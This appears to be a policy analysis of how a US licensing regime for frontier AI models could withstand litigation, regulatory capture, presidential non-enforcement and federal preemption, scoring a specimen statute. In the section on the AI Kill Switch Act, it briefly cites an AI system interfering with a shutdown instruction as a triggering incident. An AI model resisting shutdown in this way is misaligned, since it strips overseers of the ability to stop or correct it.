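| Former industry staff | Share of deciders who worked for an applicant in the past five years, and of leavers who join one within two | Few other people have the skills |

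*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that an honest regulator could appear to favour established firms because it is cautious about approvals it cannot undo and learns from experience. When checking for capture, an observer should therefore compare applications that posed similar risks.

Suppose an AI commission refuses two of 24 applications from large developers (8%) and six of 16 from small ones (38%). Suppose also that tests gave worrying results for eight of the large developers' models and 12 of the small developers', and that the commission refused only models from this group. Within the group, it refused 25% of the large developers' models and 50% of the small developers'. If it had picked its eight refusals at random from those 20 models, large developers would have received two or fewer about 26% of the time. This gap is a reason to read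 the eight decisions closely, but it isn't enough to conclude that anyone has captured the commission.

With so few frontier developers, it might take years of decisions to distinguish bias from chance. Unpublished conditions and staff moves would be useful evidence sooner, because even one case can be revealing. For example, if an evaluator recommended approval in May and joined the applicant in July, an investigator would have reason to review that approval first.

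## Who controls the agency and what the next government can undo

Regulatory capture usually takes years, but an election can put opponents of licensing in charge of the agency in a day. How quickly they can end the regime depends first on its legal form.

| Form | How a new government ends it | Typical time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal practice | Officials stop asking | None | Government approval of early GPT-5.6 customers |
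| Executive order | The president signs another order | A day | The 2023 AI order |
| Guidance | The agency withdraws it, usually without public comment | Days or weeks | A published interpretation of "release" |
| Rule | The agency proposes a repeal, takes comments and gives reasons | Often a year or more | The car safety rule in *State Farm* |
| Statute | Congress passes a repeal and the president signs it | Years, if ever | The Affordable Care Act, which survived a repeal attempt in 2017 |

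### Two Biden measures that did not last

President Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the companies' duty to report under the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have put that duty into regulation, but did not finish it before Trump took office. The AI testing institute that the department had set up soon after the order survived the revocation. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and later relied on it to test new models.

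The AI Diffusion Rule was closer to licensing. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, published it in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It would have imposed the first export controls on model weights and a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. Companies had to comply by May 15, but on May 13 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Under Secretary Kessler told BIS not to enforce it in the meantime, so companies could ignore the rule even though it had not been formally repealed.

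An ordinary licensing rule would be harder to drop than the Diffusion Rule. Export controls are exempt from the APA's rulemaking steps, so BIS did not need to take comments on a repeal or defend its reasons under arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Diffusion Rule was also so new that few companies had an interest in keeping it. After several years under a licensing rule, developers that had paid to comply might defend it, because a repeal would help rivals that had not paid.

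Congress can also cancel rules that an agency finishes late in a presidency. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a recent rule by simple majority in each house, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. A new Congress can reach back to rules from roughly the last five months of the previous administration. The president must sign the cancellation, but a new president of the other party usually will. In 2017 Congress cancelled more than a dozen Obama-era rules this way, including one on the privacy of internet customers. After a cancellation, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law to allow it. An AI commission that published its first testing rule in a president's final autumn could therefore lose both the rule and the power to issue a similar one.

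### How Loper Bright limits reversals

*Chevron* often let a new government reinterpret a statute, sometimes even after a court had ruled on its meaning. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court let agencies replace a court's reading of an ambiguous statute with a reasonable reading of their own.

Net neutrality shows how *Loper Bright* has made it harder for an agency to change its reading of a statute. The FCC can impose net neutrality only if internet access is a "telecommunications service" and not an "information service". The agency classified it as a telecommunications service in 2015, an information service in 2017 and a telecommunications service again in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and ruled that "information service" was the best reading of the statute. Congress would now probably have to pass a new law before the FCC could restore net neutrality.

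A similar ruling could either protect or cripple AI licensing. Suppose a statute requires a licence to "release" a model, and an appeals court decides that selling access over the internet counts. A later commission could not exempt online models by deciding that only publishing the weights is a release. But if the court had excluded online access, a commission that favoured licensing could not require licences for it. The first major case would therefore matter more than it would have under *Chevron*, and both sides would have reason to choose its facts and court carefully.

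Each new commission can change choices that Congress has delegated, such as where to set a computing threshold. An express delegation therefore makes a regime easier for the next government to weaken, although it also helps the regime survive in court.

### The end of the independent commission

Many proposals for AI licensing, including Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework, rely on an independent body. In the United States, such a body was usually a commission whose members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a good reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out that design for almost any agency that regulates companies.

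In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Trump said only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to fire the officials who use it so that voters can hold someone responsible for what they do. He added that agencies protected from the president tend to fall under the influence of Congress instead.

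Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her other objections, including that the majority never properly explained why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Reserve's governors because of the Reserve's distinct history, which an AI commission would lack.

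Roberts counted making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies as executive powers. A licensing commission would need at least the first two. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which advocates of AI licensing often cite as a model, among the agencies at issue after the ruling. Trump had already dismissed one of its members in June 2025.

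If Congress gave AI commissioners protection from dismissal anyway, a court would probably strike out only that clause and leave the commission in place, with its powers under the president's control. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had foreseen this. Congress may find it difficult to take the power back, since a president would probably veto the bill.

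The law still limits presidential control. A president could dismiss a commissioner who refused to block a model from a company the president disliked, but the replacement would have to give lawful reasons for blocking it, and a court could review those reasons.

A body with fewer powers might keep its independence. Roberts noted that not every office exercises executive power, and mentioned earlier cases on bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a board from removal if the board only tested frontier models and published the results, and someone else decided on licences. The Court left the exact boundary to later cases.

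The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's influence, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority vote. These could work badly for licensing, because a president can dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty. In July 2026, for example, the five-seat FTC approved a proposal by two votes to none. If an AI law required four votes out of five to grant a licence, two members could not grant any, and every new model would have to wait. Similarly, from February to August 2017, the federal energy regulator had too few members to approve major gas pipelines.

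### When the agency will not enforce the law

A president who cannot repeal a statute can often decline to enforce it. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days, and later extended the delay several times. The Attorney General also wrote to companies such as Apple and Google, assuring them they would not be liable for carrying the app. Congress had passed the law with large majorities from both parties, but nobody forced the government to enforce it.

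In *Slaughter*, Roberts repeated that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue people who break the law. A president could therefore announce that the government would not punish anyone for releasing an unlicensed model.

Developers might still be cautious, because releasing an unlicensed model would remain illegal and the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. A company that broke the law under one president could face a large fine under the next. That risk would deter some companies, though probably not one that expected to earn far more than the fine.

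An unwilling commission could also approve every application. This would be easier to challenge in court than non-enforcement, because granting a licence is a final agency action. A rival that had paid for better safeguards might have standing to sue, and the commission would have to explain why it had approved a dangerous model. A president who wanted to end licensing might therefore prefer to stop enforcement.

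A government hostile to AI companies could instead leave applications unanswered, which would turn the licensing regime into a ban.

### Old rules and new plaintiffs

A licensing rule that survives its first lawsuits can face new ones much later. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on the fees shops pay when customers use debit cards. The government argued that the six-year limit for suing had run out before the shop opened. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the suit was in time, because the rule could not have injured the shop before then. Justice Jackson warned of a "tsunami of lawsuits". In August 2025, 14 years after the Federal Reserve issued the rule, a federal judge found it unlawful but put the ruling on hold during an appeal.

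Even if Congress set a deadline for challenging a licensing rule that ran from the date of the rule, the rule might still be open to challenge years later. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave companies 60 days to challenge certain agency orders. It held that judges in later enforcement cases may still decide whether the agency read the statute correctly, unless Congress has said otherwise. A developer sued for releasing an unlicensed model could therefore challenge an old rule as part of its defence.

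*Trump v. CASA* limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need for complete relief, so if one AI developer won an injunction against a licensing statute, its competitors would still need licences. This limit would protect an AI law less than a law that affects thousands of companies, because there are so few frontier developers that they could all join one lawsuit.

*CASA* also makes it harder to stop a government from dismantling the regime. Suppose a president ordered the commission to stop requiring licences, and Illinois sued and won. The government would argue that the injunction should protect only Illinois. The state could answer that a dangerous model on sale in Indiana threatens people in Illinois too, so complete relief has to be national. That argument fits AI better than most subjects, but judges could still reject it. *CASA* also leaves open whether a court can set aside an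 unlawful repeal rule for everyone under the APA.

### State laws that Washington does not run

State officials do not answer to the president, so they can keep enforcing state laws when federal enforcement stops. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, though none requires permission to release a model.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
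- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports.

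*Loper Bright* interprets the federal APA, so it does not bind state judges reading these laws. Each state has its own constitution, procedure statute and precedents. California courts vary the weight they give an agency's interpretation with the circumstances, much as federal courts do under *Skidmore*. Illinois courts have traditionally deferred more to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Wisconsin's supreme court and Florida's voters both ended deference in 2018. A state regulator's view of what counts as a "critical safety incident" could therefore hold up in court in one state but not in another.

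### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. A president cannot do this alone, but Trump has tried to pressure the states. In December 2025 he ordered the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. In the same order he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify those laws by March 11, 2026. It had still not published a list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared, after the Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit on April 24.

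Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems became the main target. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The litigation may have contributed to the change, but legislators had already been reconsidering the law for some time.

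ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states continued to pass AI laws. Challenging state laws on interstate commerce grounds may also be difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC lacks authority to preempt state law. *Loper Bright* helps the states because no court has to accept the FTC's reading of the federal statute.

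Congress has much more power than the president or the FTC to preempt state laws. The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, included a three-year preemption clause, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower and would bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

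Developers have a reasonable case for a single national standard, since three states already have different rules and more may follow. But preempting state laws would make the whole system depend on one federal agency. If a later president stopped enforcing the federal law, the state laws would stay blocked, because the federal statute would preempt them whether or not it was enforced. The country could then have less protection than before Congress acted.

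Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that overriding state laws would require a bipartisan compromise. The Democrats' victories in November made that more likely to be true. Later that month, Rep. Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. State law would remain a backstop, but someone would have to decide which law was more protective. If a federal law required two audits a year and Illinois required one stricter audit, a developer might not know which to follow until a court decided.

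## Draft a regime that lasts, and score one

Congress can choose the wording of an AI licensing law, but not the judges, companies and presidents that the law will face. Almost every clause that makes a regime more durable also has a drawback.

| Drafting choice | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and an explicit grant of power | A claim that Congress never authorised licensing | Findings narrow the law's purpose, so a danger they omit is harder to cover later |
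| A threshold the agency can revise, with criteria | Ageing, and a claim of excessive delegation | Opponents can challenge each revision, and a later government can reverse it |
| A refusal standard tied to named harms | Vague or political refusals | The agency cannot refuse over a danger nobody foresaw |
| A deadline with a stated result on expiry | Delay that works as a hidden refusal | If silence means consent, a short-staffed agency lets untested models through |
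| Written reasons | Pretext, and excuses invented later | Staff time, and more text for opponents to attack |
| Fast review in one court | Years of uncertainty and conflicting rulings | One bad precedent affects every later case |
| Severability, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes out part | One loss ending the whole regime | The remainder may work in a way Congress never wanted |
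| Publication of every condition | Secret deals | Some conditions could reveal how to misuse a model |
| Limits on requests outside the process | De facto licensing | Officials lose a quick way to solve small problems |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Capture | The agency can hire from a smaller pool of experts |
| A short emergency power that lapses | Improvised use of other laws | The danger may outlast the order |

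Several of these clauses already exist in draft in the FRONTIER Act, which shows how to limit a power to stop models, although it does not license them. Under the House text, the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift an emergency order. The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. A developer sued for disobeying a final order may not challenge the order's validity, which closes the route that *McLaughlin* left open for late challenges. The bill also settles the dispute over what counts as "training" by counting operations used for later refinement of a model towards the threshold.

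The bill has gaps that a licensing law should not copy. None of the nine sections that Rep. Trahan's office summarised covers findings or severability. The conflict-of-interest rules cover auditors, so a licensing law would need its own rules for the officials who decide. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that lapsed. Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days, but the public might never learn what a developer had promised before it lapsed.

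Limits on outside requests are the hardest of these clauses to write. Congress could extend the disclosure recommended by the Center for American Progress to cover informal requests, by requiring officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing and publish it within 30 days. It would have to exempt ordinary technical contact, since an official who learns of a serious security flaw should be able to call the company immediately. But officials could then use the exempt calls to apply pressure.

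The statute should also define its standard for refusal. In a June 2026 essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Dario Amodei called for a power to block models that outside assessors found to present "unacceptable risks", and for protection against political favouritism. Congress would undermine that protection if it copied "unacceptable risks" into law without defining it.

### How long a rule takes

Studies differ widely on how long it takes to make a federal rule, partly because they start counting at different points. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from proposal to final rule, with 46% of the rules taking less than a year. That count excludes the agency's work before the proposal. Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda and found an average of about two and a half years for economically significant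 rules, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). In Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, the average rises to 4.4 years when the agency also asks for comments before drafting a proposal.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules. They took about four years on average to complete, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small and not representative.

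AI companies release models much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The last two came 75 days apart, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. The four releases came 69 days apart on average.

| Measure of rulemaking | Typical time | OpenAI releases in that time, at one every 69 days |
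|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute: proposal to final rule | 401 days | 6 |
| Public Citizen: agenda to final rule | 2.5 years | 13 |
| GAO: start to final rule, 16 cases | 4 years | 21 |

This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an agency needs a new rule only when the dangers change, and a new model version doesn't always change them. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2, for example, partly for its lower cost. But an AI commission would also face delays that these averages may hide. Mark and Scher warn that the commission might need White House clearance each time it changed the questions it asked companies. They say clearance can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268.

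Setting a deadline for the rules may not help much. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. Congress has often set requirements for FAA rulemaking, but GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the agency met them in at most half of its efforts. A licensing law should therefore contain a starting threshold and a basic refusal standard that apply before the commission has written any rules.

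### Narrow text ages, broad text invites trouble

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power developers need to reach a given capability halves each year. A commission proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to catch models with a certain dangerous ability. If the rule took the average 401 days to become final, developers could by then build such models with about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If it took two and a half years, they would need only about 1.8 × 10²⁵. Even if the rule held up in court, its threshold would miss models the commission wanted to cover.

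Setting the threshold in dollars can make this worse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. When those prices fall by half, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so the law covers fewer models. Meanwhile, better training methods reduce the number of operations a dangerous model needs. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definition by rule every year, which is faster than most agencies manage.

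Congress could instead cover "any model that the Commission considers dangerous". That wording would never go out of date, but a developer could argue that Congress had delegated too much power. It would also give officials more leverage in private, because a company that could not tell whether the law covered its model would have good reason to agree to whatever the commission asked.

A sensible compromise is to fix in statute the parts that should change slowly, such as the named harms and the deadline, and let the commission revise thresholds and tests. Congress could also write a threshold that halved every January unless the commission set another figure. The threshold would then keep falling without any official having to act, even under a government that had lost interest. But Congress could guess the wrong rate. After five years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have fallen to about 3 ×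 10²⁴, and the law might cover many harmless models.

An agency can sometimes act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that from January 2013 to January 2025, agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without proposing them first, and 55 of those were responses to Covid-19. Agencies usually relied on the good-cause exception, but Congress can also waive the comment period, as it did for emergency loans to small businesses in 2020. For AI, Congress could allow an interim rule that lowered the threshold immediately and expired after a year unless the commission completed the normal process.

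Congress should allow this shortcut only for lowering the threshold, because otherwise a hostile commission could use it to exempt almost every model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the threshold can only rise, and no increase can take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

### A specimen statute with a 45-day review

The table scores an invented licensing bill that a committee might write. A clause gets 2 points if it is sound, 1 if it works but has a gap, and 0 if a court would probably object to it or officials could easily abuse it.

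| Specimen clause | Score | Main weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No person may release a frontier model without a licence from the Commission." | 2 | It does not cover training | Add findings on the dangers of release |
| A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "or another figure that the Commission sets by rule". | 1 | It sets no conditions for changing the figure | List criteria, and count later refinement as training |
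| The Commission shall grant a licence unless it finds "a substantial chance" that the model would materially contribute to mass casualties or severe damage to critical infrastructure. | 2 | It misses unforeseen harms | Let Congress add harms later |
| The Commission shall decide "within 45 days of receiving a complete application". | 0 | The Commission decides when an application is complete, and silence has no stated result | Count from submission, and allow release on day 46 unless a judge grants an extension |
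| The Commission shall give written reasons for a refusal. | 1 | Nobody can check lenient decisions | Require reasons for every decision |
| The Commission may attach "any conditions it considers appropriate". | 0 | It could privately demand almost anything | Tie conditions to the named harms, and make unpublished ones unenforceable |
| The D.C. Circuit shall hear all challenges and expedite them. | 1 | It gives no date for a ruling | Set a timetable for the government's evidence and the ruling |
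| If a court strikes out one provision, the rest remains in force. | 1 | The licence could survive without its deadline | Say what replaces each provision |
| The Commission may suspend a released model that presents an imminent risk of the named harms. | 1 | The order has no end date | Make it lapse after 30 days unless the Commission makes new findings |
| The Commission may fine anyone who releases an unlicensed model. | 1 | A court may require a jury | Sue for the fine in federal court |
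| Commissioners may not own shares in a developer. | 1 | It ignores staff and future jobs | Cover evaluators, and restrict moves to applicants for two years |
| No clause on requests outside the process. | 0 | Officials can avoid every other safeguard | Require written, published requests |

The bill scores 11 out of 24. The three zeros are more informative than the total, because a few strong clauses cannot make up for a fatal one. If a court treated releasing a model as speech, it could strike down the whole licensing requirement because of the fourth clause, but the weak rule on share ownership could not have that effect.

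Suppose a developer applies on March 1. The commission asks for more test results and declares the application complete on April 10. The 45 days then end on May 25, 85 days after the developer applied. That is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's recent models, and a rival might have released something better by then. Willison (2026) wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the model people considered best changed five times around November 2025, among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

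Under the repaired clause, the developer could release its model on April 16 unless the commission had refused the licence or persuaded a judge to grant an extension. This would be safe only if the commission had enough staff to finish its reviews on time. If six developers each submitted a model every 70 days and each review took 45 days, the commission would have about four models under review on average (6 × 45 ÷ 70 ≈ 3.9). It would need more than four teams of evaluators because applications would sometimes arrive together. Congress could weaken licensing without changing the law by cutting the budget for those teams.

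### How the risks combine

Suppose developers challenge three parts of the specimen statute. They argue that Congress delegated too much power over the threshold, that the 45-day wait violates the First Amendment, and that the commission cannot impose fines without a jury. Assume the government has a 70% chance of winning each point. This figure is an illustrative guess and does not come from the studies of agency win rates.

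If the points are independent and the law needs all three to hold, its chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. For the law to have an even chance, each point would need about a 79% chance of holding. The government is more likely to lose exactly one point (44%) than to win all three, so the consequences of a single loss matter a great deal.

Severability helps most when Congress says what should replace each part a court strikes down. For example, if the commission could not change the threshold, the original 10²⁶ would remain. If the wait were unconstitutional, developers would still have to submit their models for testing but could release them in the meantime. If the fines needed a jury, the government could sue for them in court. A general severability clause is weaker, because a judge would still ask whether the remaining parts could work together and whether Congress would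 have wanted them on their own.

The three points may not be independent, since a judge who distrusts regulators might rule against the government on all of them. To represent this, suppose the law is equally likely to face a sympathetic court, where the government has a 90% chance of winning each point, or a hostile one, where it has a 50% chance. The average for each point is still 70%.

| How the three points are related | All three must hold | Only the fines can go | Any one part can go |
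|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 49% | 78% |
| Partly linked, as above | 43% | 53% | 74% |
| Fully linked, so all win or all lose | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the points are linked, a law without severability is safer than simple multiplication suggests. Severability also helps less, because a court that strikes down one part is more likely to strike down the others.

Winning one point could also make another harder to win. To show that Congress limited the commission's power, the government might stress that the law targets models that explain how to make particular weapons, but that would make the law look more like a restriction on the content of speech. In the most extreme case, where the government never loses more than one point at once, it wins all three only 10% of the time.

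A regime that survives its lawsuits could still be captured, or dismantled by a hostile government. Suppose it has an 80% chance of escaping capture and then a 60% chance of surviving a hostile government. If it can do without any one of its three legal parts, its overall chance of lasting is about 38% (0.78 × 0.8 × 0.6). If it needs all three, the chance is about 16%. These risks may also be linked, since a captured agency would have fewer defenders when a new government tried to weaken it.

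### Three rival designs

A fragile licensing law could still be worth passing if the alternatives protected people less. The table compares licensing with three other designs.

| | Licensing | Audits with liability | Disclosure alone | Power to block after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a dangerous model before release? | Yes | Only if fear of lawsuits or a bad audit persuades the developer | Only if publicity persuades the developer | No |
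| Main legal weakness | Prior restraint | Proof that the model caused the harm | Compelled speech | Evidence and notice for each order |
| Main route to capture or favouritism | Approvals and private conditions | Auditors who depend on developers' fees | Companies choose what to reveal | Officials act only against companies they dislike |
| If a president stops enforcing it | Unlicensed releases go unpunished | Private lawsuits continue | Companies may publish less | Nobody uses the power |

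**Audits with liability.** This is the hardest of the three for a president to dismantle, because injured people can sue without an official's help. But if a developer worth $40 billion caused $200 billion of damage, it could pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of lawsuits would deter it too little. It can also be hard to prove that a model, rather than the person using it, caused an attack.

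The FRONTIER Act would provide more auditing than liability. It would shield licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might encourage firms to become auditors, but it would remove one reason for them to be strict. An auditor could still lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, which should leave room for ordinary negligence claims.

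**Disclosure alone.** Disclosure suits a government that does not yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad policies, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 produces evidence by making companies publish their safety practices, and the report argues that public bodies should verify those disclosures. It calls the law a critical first step and says more should follow.

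Without verification, disclosure depends on how honest and thorough companies are. Even an accurate report does not stop anyone from releasing a model. Disclosure is therefore a good source of evidence for a later licensing law, but it should not replace one if a single release could cause great harm.

**A power to block after release** lets most models reach the public without delay. The clearest example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Examples include a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people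 or causes $100 million of damage.

The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issuance. It could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would have no end date. After an agency hearing, the Secretary could also impose fines of up to $20 million a day, which raises the same jury question as the specimen statute.

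Requiring an incident makes an order easier to defend, since the government can point to something that has happened, but it may also prevent the government from acting until it is too late. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, makes a related criticism of the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would see many small incidents but could "only act on large events". A model also can't be recalled once people have downloaded its weights. The Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so a new company's first model would not be covered initially.

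Licensing is therefore most useful for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A model that stays on the company's servers is easier to withdraw, so audits and the power to block it after release may be enough, unless the first misuse could be catastrophic. Congress could require disclosure and audits for every frontier model, and licences only for irreversible releases. If a court struck down the licensing requirement, the other duties would remain. Developers could respond by keeping more models closed, which would make dangerous ones easier to withdraw but deprive researchers and small companies of models they can run themselves.
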